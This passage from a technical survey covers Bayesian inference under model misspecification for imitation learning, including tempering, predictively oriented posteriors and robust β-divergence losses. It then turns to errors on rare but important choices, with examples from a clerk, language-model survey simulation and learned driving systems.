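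Tanaka's basic method also assumes independent observations. The posterior for the streaky demonstrator was only a third as wide as it should have been, so the learning rate η should be 1/9. Resampling single choices would miss the streaks and leave η near 1. Tanaka gives a version that resamples whole groups of observations, but the groups must be independent of each other.

A simpler proposal is to choose the smallest η that passes a check comparing the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, shows that this can fail completely in linear regression with normally distributed noise. If the noise variance is known and the prior is flat, the check gives the same result for every η. If the variance is unknown and the prior is a standard uninformative one, the result depends on η, the sample size and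 the number of predictors, but not on the data. The method then usually selects the smallest η on the grid. In Le's simulations, its 90% prediction intervals contained 97% to 99% of outcomes and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from ordinary Bayes or from choosing η on held-out data. With an informative prior, these results no longer hold exactly, but a weakly informative prior changes them little.

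### The loss that matters for an imitator

Ordinary log loss suits an imitator that samples its action from the averaged forecast. It also suits one that draws a model according to the posterior weights and then samples an action from that model, because both methods give each action the same probability for a single choice. SafeBayes's score instead measures how well the drawn model would predict on its own. That score is relevant if the imitator draws one model and keeps using it, or if someone uses the forecasts to minimize squared error.

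The two scores can favor different learning rates. In the regression run that Grünwald and van Ommen examined, ordinary Bayes had an excellent log loss, but SafeBayes's score was better at a lower rate. The opposite happens with the two coins when the true probability is 0.6. A higher rate moves weight to the closer coin faster on average, so SafeBayes tends to select η = 1. Yet whatever the number of heads and tails so far, the forecast at η = 0.29 is never farther from 0.6 than the ordinary Bayes forecast, and it is usually closer. Over an infinitely long record, the lower rate reduces total log loss by about 4 nats.

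That saving is small because both posteriors eventually settle on the 0.8 coin. A rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/n can prevent this. After n tosses with η = 2.5/n, the log odds in favor of the 0.8 coin are typically about 2.5 × 0.277 = 0.69 nats, which gives it a weight of about 2/3. The forecast therefore stays close to 0.6 however long the record becomes. This does not contradict McLatchie and colleagues' theorem, because η times the number of observations no longer grows.

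Methods that choose η by held-out log loss can find such rates even when the true distribution is unknown. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, simulated a regression in which the model left out one of three predictors and assumed too little noise. As the sample size n grew, SafeBayes's rate approached a constant, but the rate that gave the mixture the best cross-validated log loss shrank roughly like 1/n. This is probably because a wide posterior also widens the mixture's forecast, which makes up for the noise the model leaves out.

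With such a rate, the posterior no longer identifies which single model is best. Ray and colleagues prove that η must shrink more slowly than 1/n for the posterior to approach a bell curve around the best-fitting value. For the posterior's average to match that value closely enough for standard statistical theory, η must shrink more slowly than 1/√n. Methods for selecting the rate can also be unstable. Some chose an infinite rate part of the time, which keeps only the best-fitting model, and a rate close to zero the rest of the time.

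Tempering can reach only some of the possible averages. For a given record and prior, each η gives one set of weights, between the prior and full weight on the best-fitting model. With two coins of equal prior weight, varying η produces every average that favors the better coin, including the right forecast of 0.6. With a thousand models, varying η still traces only a single path through the possible weights, and the best average usually lies off that path.

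## Remedies that change the loss or the target of learning

At every fixed positive learning rate, the posterior over the two coins concentrates on the 0.8 coin, although the demonstrator chooses heads with probability 0.6. Tempering changes only how fast this happens. Improving the final forecast requires a different rule for setting the weights, a different loss or a different model class.

One small change is to flatten the forecasts as well as the weights. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, mention a proposal by Wu and Martin to raise each model's predicted probabilities to the power η too. At η = 0.29, the 0.8 coin's forecast of heads becomes 0.8^0.29 ÷ (0.8^0.29 + 0.2^0.29), or 0.60, which is right. But the same power also flattens any forecasts that were already accurate.

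### Scoring the average instead of the models

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, change the rule for setting the weights. In the trade-off behind Bayes' rule, the first term is the average of the models' log losses. A predictively oriented (PrO) posterior averages the forecasts first and then takes the log loss, so it minimizes:

log loss of the averaged forecast on the record + KL divergence of the weights from the prior

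For the two coins, with heads on 60% of tosses, the losses per toss are:

| Weight on the 0.8 coin | Average of the coins' losses | Loss of the averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.916 | 0.693 |
| 2/3 | 0.870 | 0.673 |
| 1 | 0.778 | 0.778 |

The middle column changes in a straight line as weight moves from one coin to the other, so its lowest value is always at an end. The last column curves, with its lowest value at a weight of 2/3, where the averaged forecast is 0.6. As the record grows, the total loss outweighs the prior, and the weights approach 1/3 and 2/3. With equal prior weights, the forecast is 0.58 after 6 heads in 10 tosses and 0.597 after 60 heads in 100. Ordinary Bayes gives 0.76 and 0.80 for the same records.

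The weights stay there because a model's credit for each choice is its own probability for that choice divided by the averaged forecast's probability. The log odds between two models equal their prior log odds plus the difference in their total credit. When the forecast is 0.6, each coin's credit averages exactly 1 per toss. If the forecast rose to 0.8, the 0.2 coin would average 1.75 per toss and the 0.8 coin would still average 1, so weight would move back toward the 0.2 coin.

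With this method, each new choice changes the averaged forecast, which also changes every model's credit for all earlier choices. There is no simple rule for updating the previous weights, so the predictor has to solve the problem again from the whole record. The method also lacks the coherence that Bissiri and colleagues required.

With a finite class, the problem is convex and standard optimization methods can solve it. Models with adjustable parameters are harder because the PrO posterior has no explicit formula. McLatchie and colleagues approximate it with a set of interacting parameter values. They acknowledge that this method takes a lot of computation, needs careful tuning and, in its naive form, is infeasible for high-dimensional problems. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, make the computation easier by using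 ordinary sampling algorithms to sample m copies of the parameters jointly. The three parts of their bound on the forecast's error are the error of the best average in the class, a sampling error that shrinks with more data, and a term proportional to 1/m.

Some applications need a different or modified method, not just faster computing. *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (2026) develops a separate method for tracking a state that changes over time, a task for which the usual algorithms are too slow. In *Overcoming Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inference of Molecular Signalling Networks* (2026), applying PrO posteriors directly gave unsatisfactory results, so the method had to change to handle regression parameters that were not of interest.

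### How well it predicts

McLatchie and colleagues first tried the method on bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown center. They drew 1,000 points from each of four sources: one of these bell curves, a mixture with 20% of its weight centered at −2 and 80% at 2, a mixture of three equally weighted curves, and a distribution with very heavy tails. For this test they replaced log loss with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two distributions by the similarity of samples drawn from them.

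On the first source, the PrO posterior behaved much like a generalized Bayesian posterior that used the same score. On the other three, the generalized Bayesian posterior predicted roughly a single bell curve, while the PrO posterior spread its weight over several centers and followed the shape of the data. The second source is a continuous version of the two coins. The single bell curve closest to it under log loss would be centered at 1.2, between the two peaks.

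They also prove, more generally, that if some average of the models predicts better than every single model, then with enough data the PrO posterior's forecast is strictly better in expectation than the matching Bayesian one. Under their main conditions, its gap to the best average shrinks about as fast as (ln n)/√n. If the class contains the truth, any accuracy lost by using the PrO posterior is at most of that order. The proof assumes independent data, and log loss needs extra technical conditions.

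In a test on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, the task was to predict redshift, which has a long tail of high values. The intervals from ordinary Bayes were too narrow, especially at nominal levels above 90%. The PrO intervals had much better coverage, probably because an average of models can have a longer tail than any one of them.

McLatchie and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to 5,988 putts by professional golfers, with distance as the only input. The ordinary Bayesian posterior for the effect of distance concentrated around one value, while the PrO posterior had two peaks. They suggest there may be two groups of golfers. But the data contain only a distance and a result for each putt, so two groups and a single curve of a different shape can give the same success rate at every distance. The two peaks suggest that one logistic curve is not enough, but they don't show why.

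### What averaging cannot add

A PrO posterior can at best reach the closest point in the convex hull. Like tempering, it can't add a distinction that is missing from every model, so with the coffee and coin models it still gives coffee a probability of about one half every morning for the demonstrator who alternates between coffee and tea.

The weights are also the same in every situation. *Predictive variational inference for flexible regression models* (2026) connects a related method to mixtures of experts whose weights do not depend on the inputs. Suppose the demonstrator drinks coffee on 90% of workdays and 10% of weekend days, and the class has one model that always gives coffee a probability of 0.9 and another that always gives it 0.1. Ordinary Bayes settles on the first model and loses 0.83 nats per day. The PrO posterior gives the first model a weight of 5/7, so it forecasts coffee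 with probability 0.67 every day and loses 0.63 nats. A predictor that switched models at the weekend would lose 0.33 nats.

McLatchie and colleagues accept this limit. They prove that the forecasts become calibrated if some average of the models matches the truth, but otherwise generally remain miscalibrated, however much data there is.

### Losses that ignore surprises

A different remedy keeps Bayes' rule but replaces log loss. A model that gives a choice a probability near zero has an enormous log loss if that choice occurs, so a few corrupted entries can determine which model wins. Jewson reviews several alternatives that limit this effect. A common one is the β-divergence, where β is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss discounts surprises. For a model that gives option y the probability p(y), *β-Cores* (2020) uses a loss of this form when the person chooses x:

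loss = −((1 + β)/β) × p(x)^β + sum over all options y of p(y)^(1 + β)

A small change in one of the model's parameters changes the log loss by minus the change in ln p(x). It changes the first term of the new loss by (1 + β) × p(x)^β times as much. The factor 1 + β is the same for every choice, so each choice is weighted by p(x)^β. The second term doesn't depend on which option the person chose. It corrects for the weighting, so that a true model still has the lowest expected loss.

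At β = 0.5, a choice the model gave probability 0.99 has a weight of 0.995, one it gave 0.01 has a weight of 0.1, and one it gave one in a million has a weight of 0.001. As β approaches zero, all the weights approach 1 and the method becomes ordinary Bayes.

Updating with the β-divergence works well against corrupted data. In an example in *On the Stability of General Bayesian Inference* (2023), the model fitted this way still described most of the observations after outliers had pulled the ordinary Bayesian fit away from them. *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (2018) points out that the designer doesn't have to model the outliers separately. The usual models keep the same parameters, with the same meaning.

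A person's rare choices can look exactly like outliers. *Robustness of Bayesian ordinal response model against outliers via divergence approach* (2023) studies responses on an ordered scale, such as survey answers, and shows that a sufficiently extreme observation has almost no influence on the posterior. Ignoring such an observation helps if someone ticked the wrong box, but not if they meant their answer. Manchanda and colleagues traced unpredicted bail decisions and found both data errors and decisions with real reasons. The weight p(x)^β depends only on the probability that the model gave the choice, so it does not distinguish the two or account for how much the choice matters.

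Suppose a demonstrator drinks coffee on 59% of mornings and tea on 40%, and on the other 1% drinks neither because of a blood test. The class has two models:

| | Coffee | Tea | Neither | KL divergence | β-divergence (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 | | |
| First model | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.000001 | 0.082 | 0.002 |
| Second model | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

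The second model is closer in KL divergence because it gets the rare choice right, while the first is closer in β-divergence because it is more accurate about coffee and tea. An imitator that learned with the robust loss would eventually skip its drink about once in a million mornings instead of once in a hundred. An imitator that used a PrO posterior with log loss would put about 42% of the weight on the second model and skip its drink on 0.4% of mornings, with a KL divergence of only 0.005.

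If the class contained the demonstrator's true probabilities, minimizing the robust loss would recover them, including the 1% for the rare choice, though this would take somewhat more data. The rare choice disappears only because both models are wrong and the loss determines which error is worse.

The designer must also choose β. *Adaptation of the Tuning Parameter in General Bayesian Inference with Robust Divergence* (2021) notes that such a tuning parameter is not a parameter of the model, so the predictor can't learn it in the usual way. The same β can also have very different effects depending on how the data are described. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) warns of trouble with high-dimensional observations, whose probabilities are small even when nothing unusual has happened. If a designer treats 20 fair yes-or-no choices as one observation,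 every possible outcome has a probability of about one in a million, and at β = 0.5 even a typical outcome gets a weight of about 0.001.

### Testing whether the class is wrong

Ordinary and PrO posteriors give nearly the same forecasts after enough data if the class contains the truth. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, turn this into a test:

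1. Compute both posteriors from the same record.
2. Measure the squared maximum mean discrepancy between their forecasts at each recorded input, and average the results.
3. Simulate many new records from the fitted model, using the same inputs, and repeat the first two steps on each.
4. Reject the model class if the real record gives a larger average than nearly all the simulated ones.

The simulated records show how far the two forecasts differ by chance when the class is right. In three simple regression problems, the test clearly distinguished the right classes from the wrong ones. Changing the relative weight of the data and the prior by a factor of eight in either direction made little difference.

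The test is weaker with short records. Liu and colleagues tried 100, 1,000 and 10,000 observations in one of the problems. As the records got longer, the gap between the forecasts stayed about the same for the wrong class but shrank in the simulated records, so the wrong class became easier to detect. Detection became harder as they raised the number of parameters from 5 to 20 and then 50, although the test still rejected the wrong class at 50.

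The test cannot detect some errors at any sample size. The two forecasts separate only if an average of models predicts better than the best single model, a condition Grünwald and van Ommen call bad misspecification. With the two coins and a true probability of 0.6, the forecasts approach 0.8 and 0.6, so the test can detect the problem even though hypercompression would not reveal it. But if the demonstrator alternates between coffee and tea, both posteriors settle on the coin model and the test does not detect the error.

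A check that counts changes of drink would easily detect the alternation. Over 20 mornings, the demonstrator changes drinks at all 19 opportunities, which a fair coin would do about once in half a million records. However, the designer has to think of counting the changes first. The test by Liu and colleagues doesn't require the designer to choose a feature, but it also assumes that the observations are independent given the inputs, and it doesn't identify which part of the model is wrong.

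Averaging over inputs can also hide a serious error in a rare situation. If the two forecasts disagree sharply in one situation out of a thousand and agree everywhere else, the average gap is a thousandth of what it would be if they disagreed that sharply everywhere, and can easily be too small to distinguish from chance differences.

Simulating many records also takes a lot of computation, too much for Liu and colleagues' main application, which reconstructs the speed of seismic waves underground from 256 travel times between 16 sensors. They compared the two posteriors by eye instead, which took only twice the computation of ordinary Bayes. The posteriors looked almost identical when the sensor positions were correct but clearly different when the positions were wrong, in which case ordinary Bayes was overconfident near the sensors. This was a simulated case with one kind of error, so it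 gives little idea of how often a visual check would fail.

### Enlarging the class

When a test finds a problem, the most direct response is to add better models. One way is to add averages of the existing models to the class. McLatchie and colleagues note that a mixture of M models has M times as many parameters, and that the designer must also choose priors for M and for the mixing weights. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2026) compares such a mixture with a PrO posterior for Gaussian processes, which are flexible models of curves. Adding components improved the mixture's predictions on every data set, but it could match the PrO posterior only after M was tuned for each one.

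Adding new distinctions helps more, since no average of the existing models can provide them. A model that uses yesterday's drink solves the alternation problem, and one that uses the day of the week solves the weekend problem. If the designer doesn't know which distinctions matter, the class has to cover many possible distinctions.

Mixing over many models often adds little log loss. Even with 2³⁰⁰ models, one for every subset of 300 database columns, equal prior weights keep the mixture's regret to at most 208 nats, or 0.02 nats per choice over 10,000 choices. Computing the mixture is much harder, because no computer can evaluate about 10⁹⁰ models one by one, and most classes have no shortcut like the one in context tree weighting. A trained network can approximate the mixture, but Li and Teng's worst-case bound for such approximations is useless when each model has a prior weight of 2⁻³⁰⁰.

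More computing power would not solve the whole problem. Twenty yes-or-no features distinguish 1,048,576 situations. Someone who makes 100 recorded choices a day for ten years makes about 365,000, so nearly two thirds of the situations never occur even if none repeats. A class with a separate, unrelated probability for each situation could represent any dependence on those features, but data from one situation would provide no information about the others. Predicting behavior in new situations therefore requires assuming that some situations resemble others, and those assumptions can be wrong.

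Jewson similarly argues that flexible models in general can reduce misspecification but may take a lot of computation and be harder to interpret, and that even some very complex ones may be misspecified. Adding models helps only if some of them capture what the old ones missed.

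## Errors on rare but important choices

Every usable class misses something about the person, and each omission lowers a model's posterior weight according to the log loss it adds. KL divergence weights each situation by how often it occurs, regardless of how much harm a wrong choice would do. The model with the lowest divergence can therefore fail almost every time in a situation that comes up once in ten thousand choices.

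### A clerk and a warning sign

Suppose the demonstrator is a clerk who approves or refuses requests. One request in 10,000 carries a warning sign, such as a signature that doesn't match. The clerk refuses 1% of ordinary requests and 99% of those with the sign. The record includes the sign, but no model in the class uses it, so every model gives both kinds of request the same probability of refusal. In the closest model, that probability is the clerk's overall refusal rate, 0.9999 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 0.99, or about 1.01%.

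| | Ordinary requests | Requests with the sign | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 99.99% | 0.01% | 100% |
| Clerk refuses | 1% | 99% | 1.01% |
| Closest model refuses | 1.01% | 1.01% | 1.01% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.0000005 | 4.49 | 0.00045 |

An imitator that samples from this model approves 99% of the requests with the sign, while the clerk approves 1%. The error adds 4.49 nats to the model's loss each time the sign appears, but only 0.00045 nats per decision on average. The clerk's unpredictability adds 0.0560 nats per decision to every forecaster's loss, so the model's average loss is 0.0565. Even someone who knew the 0.0560 figure would need about four million decisions before the 0.00045 gap was twice its standard error.

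If the record left out the sign, its effect on choices would count as noise in the model, as the effect of a defendant's unrecorded remorse does. The measured KL divergence would then be zero, but the imitator would still make the same mistakes.

In the realizable case, the ln(1/w) bound limits such mistakes. If the clerk's true probabilities have a prior weight of one in a million, the mixture's total expected KL divergence is at most 13.8 nats. Each request with the sign that the mixture forecasts this badly adds 4.49 nats, so the expected number of such errors is at most about three. When no model in the class uses the sign, the mixture makes this error on every request that has it.

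In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how well a learner can infer what a person wants. They measure a human model's error both by its average KL divergence over the situations the person actually meets, which is 0.00045 for the clerk, and by its largest divergence in any situation, which is 4.49. They prove that the average divergence bounds the expected error in the inferred goals under certain smoothness assumptions. They also construct cases without those assumptions where even a small worst-case divergence leads to a large error about goals. Their bound does not carry over to an imitator, which has to act in each situation as it comes. An imitator with a low average divergence can still fail completely in any situation that is rare enough.

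### When one model handles the sign correctly

A second model, the sign model, refuses 99% of requests with the sign, as the clerk does. But it refuses about 1.5% of ordinary requests instead of 1%, which adds 0.001 nats to its average log loss per ordinary request. The original model, with its single rate of 1.01%, has almost no excess loss on ordinary requests.

A warning sign appears about once every 10,000 requests. Between signs, the sign model loses 10 nats relative to the single-rate model, and when a sign appears it gains back 4.49 on average. The log odds therefore shift toward the single-rate model by about 5.5 nats per 10,000 decisions. After 100,000 decisions they favor it by about 55 nats, which is odds of roughly 10²⁴ to one. By then the clerk has received about ten requests with the sign and refused nearly all of them. With more data, the predictor gives more weight to the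 single-rate model, even though that model fails to predict these refusals.

The sign model's slightly lower accuracy on ordinary requests decides the outcome. If it were as accurate as the single-rate model on those requests, a single refusal of a request with the sign would multiply the sign model's odds by 98.

Tempering would only slow the shift toward the single-rate model, and robust losses would strengthen it because they discount surprises. A predictively oriented posterior, which scores the averaged forecast, does better. With enough data, it keeps about 19% of the weight on the sign model and predicts about a 20% chance of refusal for requests with the sign. That is a large improvement on 1%, but still far below the clerk's actual refusal rate of 99%.

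Which model is the better imitator depends on how much harm each one's errors do, which log loss does not measure. In 10,000 decisions, the single-rate model approves about one request that the clerk would have refused because of the sign, while the sign model refuses about 50 ordinary requests that the clerk would have approved. The single-rate model is the better choice if approving a request with the sign does less than about 50 times the harm of refusing an ordinary one. It is probably the worse choice if the sign means that someone is about to empty a stranger's bank account.

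### Weighting by stakes

One remedy is to multiply the log loss on important choices by a weight. The sign model loses 10 nats between warning signs and gains 4.49 nats at each one, so the break-even weight is about 2.2. Counting each request with the sign 2.3 times is enough to make the posterior shift toward the sign model instead of away from it.

That number is small, but the designer may not know enough to choose it. The designer must know beforehand which situations are important, recognize them in the record, and decide how much more they matter. A designer who knows that much about the warning sign could also build models that use it. Weighting helps most when the class already contains good models of the important situation, but they predict ordinary choices less well than other models do.

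Weighting can do harm if no model uses the sign. With a weight of 10,000, the two kinds of request count about equally, so the closest single-rate model refuses half of all requests.

The weight also has to depend on the situation, not on the choice. Weighting situations leaves the true probabilities as the best forecast in each one. If the designer instead counts every refusal ten times because refusals seem important, the forecast will be wrong even when the class contains the true model. The predictor will learn to refuse about 9% of ordinary requests instead of 1%.

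A weight above 1 acts like a learning rate above 1 for the choices it applies to. The posterior counts one decision as several independent ones, even though the record may hold only a few such decisions. Weighting each ordinary request at 1/2.3 instead gives the same ratio without this overcounting.

Finding the important situations in real data takes a lot of work. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Waymo searched driving logs for rare and difficult scenes, such as animals or furniture on the road. They defined 11 categories and wrote search criteria that used automatic labels for objects, maps and movements, along with AI models that process images and text. In one set of logs covering 6,391,012 miles, the automated search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept 30% of what it found, which left about 0.03% of the driving.

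For those miles to count as much as all the rest together, each would need a weight of about 3,300. The search also started from logs in which other software had already labeled the objects and movements. Search criteria like these can miss an important kind of scene that nobody thought to describe, and those scenes would keep their ordinary weight.

### Omission and invention

An imitator can make two kinds of error on rare choices. An omission is a failure to do something that the person does, but rarely. Approving the requests with the warning sign is an omission, because the imitator leaves out the clerk's refusals. An invention is an action that the person never takes.

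Either error adds little to log loss if it is rare. Suppose the person takes an option with a small probability p and the model gives it p/100. This omission raises the expected loss by about 3.6 × p nats per choice, which is 0.00036 nats when p is one in 10,000. Now suppose the model gives a total probability q to things the person never does and is otherwise right. Its forecasts of everything else are then too low by a factor of 1 − q, so this invention raises the loss by −ln(1 − q), or about q nats per choice when q is small. For an imitator that does something unthinkable once in 10,000 choices, the increase is only 0.0001 nats per choice.

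Omissions show up more directly in the record than inventions do. If a model gives an option a probability of one in a million and the person takes it, the model loses 13.8 nats on that one choice. The person never does the invented thing, so the only evidence against an invention is that the model gives a slightly lower probability to every choice the person does make. If the model gives the invented thing a probability of one in 10,000 at each choice, it takes about 30,000 recorded choices to build up 3 nats of evidence against it. An imitator that made 30,000 choices using this model would have done the thing about three times.

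Giving every option a minimum probability prevents infinite losses, but it also makes the imitator sometimes take options that the person never would. If there are 50 such options and the minimum is 0.0001, the imitator takes one of them in 0.5% of its choices.

If the models in the class have the wrong shape, an imitator can also frequently make choices that the person would almost never make. Suppose a person sets a dial near 10 half the time and near 20 the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around each number. If the class contains only single bell curves, the closest one is centered at 15 with a standard deviation of about 5. An imitator that samples from it makes about 31% of its choices between 13 and 17, compared with about one in a billion for the person. Only 29% of its choices fall within 1.5 of either 10 or 20, compared with nearly all of the person's. The imitator's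 most likely setting is 15, which could be disastrous if 10 and 20 are two ways to steer around an obstacle.

This error comes entirely from misspecification. The bell curve's loss is 1.6 nats per choice higher than the true process's, a gap that is easy to notice if a better model is available for comparison. Adding averages of two narrow bell curves to the class would remove the error.

Researchers who predict driving face a similar problem when they score predictions. A common measure is the average distance between the predicted path and the one the driver took, but several paths may be reasonable, and minimizing squared distance favors a path through the middle of them. Xu and colleagues therefore had expert labelers rate three paths at critical moments, on a scale from 0 to 10, and scored each prediction by how closely it matched the paths the experts preferred.

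### Rare sentences

Scarce data can produce the same errors as misspecification. About 37% of records of 10,000 decisions by the clerk contain no warning sign, so the predictor might have no relevant data to learn from even if its class includes a perfect model. A predictor with a uniform prior on how often the clerk refuses requests with a warning sign forecasts refusal with probability 92% after seeing ten such requests refused in a row, which would typically take 100,000 decisions. Unlike the effects of misspecification, these errors shrink as the relevant data accumulate.

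Language models provide a good test because most sentences are rare. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, used a language model as the demonstrator. They trained a medium-sized version of GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language to learn, which let them calculate every sentence's true probability. They then trained new models on a million sentences from it and compared the probabilities these models gave to 500,000 other sentences with the true ones.

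On average, the new models gave these sentences too little probability. This has to happen, because the average shortfall in log probability over sentences from the true source is the KL divergence, which is positive whenever the model differs from the source. The more informative result is that the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences, a pattern called omission. Sentence length may explain part of this trend, since longer sentences are less probable and contain more words to mispredict.

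To find where the missing probability had gone, the researchers made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing pieces of text. The new model gave too much probability to heavily damaged sentences, but not to the most common sentences. The shortfall and the excess were therefore both in the rare part of the distribution, where the model had moved probability from some unusual but well-formed sentences to nonsense. The shortfall was also worse when the source was more predictable.

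Misspecification in the strict sense is an unlikely cause, because some of the new models had the same design as the source. Scarce data explains part of the error. When LeBrun and colleagues kept training on fresh sentences, up to 30 million, the error fell at first and then leveled off. The rest probably comes from the training process, which finds only an approximate fit, the danger that Li and Teng's bound describes. These models were small by today's standards, and the experiment does not show how much of the error remains in larger ones.

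### Simulated survey respondents

Survey researchers have begun to test language models as substitutes for respondents. A prompt describes a real person, and the model answers the questions as that person. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes a comparison by the pollster G. Elliott Morris and the survey firm Verasight, in which about 3% of people answered "don't know" and the models almost never did. A language model can easily represent a 3% chance of that answer, so the limits of the model class probably don't explain the difference. The models' training may have favored definite answers.

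*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center study by Smith and colleagues (2026), found that simulated respondents made some answers look nearly universal, leaving out people who disagreed. The simulated respondents also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. The same team's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports that errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

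Exaggerating the differences between groups can make predictions less accurate than ignoring the groups altogether. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading language models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health to politics. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The models made the groups too similar on some topics and too different on others.

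Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, could check the simulations person by person. They used a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly, drew 500 respondents for each of two tasks, and gave three language models information from before 2023. The models then had to predict the same people's later answers. For one of the models, GPT-5.4, the results on the panel's regular questionnaires were:

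| Information about the person | Exact matches | Distance from the real spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| The same, plus a summary of past answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, plus past answers to similar questions | 53.1% | 0.306 |

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL divergence and is zero when two distributions are identical. More information about each person reduced the distance by 42%, so missing inputs caused a substantial part of the error, as they do for a model that doesn't use the warning sign. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, supports this. Simulated people whose prompts included survey answers varied more on all four scales than those with only demographic facts.

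Jia and colleagues found that accuracy was lowest for people with rare patterns of answers and for questions on which people differ widely. Unlike in the North American results, accuracy was about the same across gender, age and household stage, but they did not compare racial groups. Some of the error on rare answers is unavoidable. If 5% of people give a certain answer and nothing on record distinguishes them, a perfect imitator gives that answer 5% of the time and so matches those people only 5% of the time. Low accuracy on rare answers is therefore weaker evidence that a model leaves them out than finding them missing from the distribution of its answers.

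Scoring by exact match can even reward a system for never predicting the rare answer. In the same example, always giving the majority answer matches 95% of people, while sampling with the correct probabilities matches 90.5%. A designer who tunes a system for individual accuracy may therefore remove the rare answer entirely. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that such changes can worsen the fit to the real distribution. High average accuracy also gives little assurance about rare answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a study that simulated over 1,000 people from interview transcripts and reached a relative accuracy of 85% on a large American survey, but that figure alone doesn't measure how well the simulations handled unusual answers.

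Some of these failures occur because the right kind of data is scarce. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested a system that came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, which pollsters ask about constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. They work with Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome, but independent work supports the explanation. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites studies in which further training on survey data brought the predicted answers closer to those of human groups.

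*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that neither detailed prompts nor further training made language models reproduce the correlations between people's answers in the World Values Survey, a large international study. The cause could be the models, the training or too little data, and this result alone doesn't distinguish between them.

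A third cause is that developers train language models to do more than imitate. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes earlier work in which simulated answers were least accurate on socially sensitive topics, where they shifted toward socially desirable answers. Adding survey respondents to the data would not necessarily correct this, because this training rewards answers that many real people would not give.

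### Learned drivers in rare situations

Errors in rare situations do more damage when the imitator acts on its forecasts. *AutoAgent0* (2026) points out that rare driving interactions are underrepresented in training but can dominate safety. It describes a system that tries to correct such failures while the car is driving.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measured the effect in the CARLA driving simulator, using 100 pairs of short routes. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar scene and the other a changed version absent from the systems' training, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or hay bales blocking the whole road. Across seven learned driving systems, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the familiar ones.

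For the four best systems, they also compared the kinds of change, using a score that combines the success rate with a general driving score:

| What the changed scene requires | Average fall in score |
|---|---|
| A rarely demonstrated behavior, such as waiting at a fully blocked road | 53.6% |
| Steering around an unfamiliar obstacle | 33.6% |
| Braking for something unfamiliar | 7.2% |

The systems did best when the right response was to ignore the change and keep driving.

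Poor vision doesn't explain all of this. The driving system PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of surrounding objects from the simulator, but its score at construction sites fell from 100 to 0 when researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign. TransFuser++ failed completely when they removed the sign, though it had scored only 33 with the sign in place. Both systems had learned to respond to a familiar marker of the obstacle, and without it they drove on as if the lane were clear.

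The same tendency led models to misidentify what was on the road. PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox on the center line that wasn't in its way, apparently because cones stand in a similar position at construction sites. SimLingo, a system that produces descriptions in words, often described a car or cyclist that did not exist when it approached people walking in the road. It collided in 87% of those runs.

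A rule-based driver succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the changed ones, which shows that the routes are drivable. It does not show that rules handle surprises better than learning does, because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the driver's rules to cover the new scenes.

The systems most likely failed because cones and blocked lanes usually appeared together in the training scenes. "Change lanes for cones" and "change lanes when something blocks the lane" therefore fitted the demonstrations about equally well, and more of the same demonstrations would not separate the two rules. A few scenes with an unmarked obstacle might, but the researchers didn't retrain the systems on such scenes, so the systems might still have failed with that data. The training demonstrations also came from the simulator, not from human drivers, whose habits may be harder to learn.

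Errors on recorded choices also don't fully show how an imitator will drive. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) explains that training minimizes error in the situations the expert visited, but the imitator's small mistakes can lead it into situations the expert never demonstrated. The imitator can therefore often face situations that were rare for the expert.

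## Errors over long sequences of choices

When an imitator makes many choices in a row, it predicts each one from a history that includes its own earlier choices, including any mistakes. A predictor that only forecasts the demonstrator's choices doesn't have this problem, because a bad forecast doesn't change the history.

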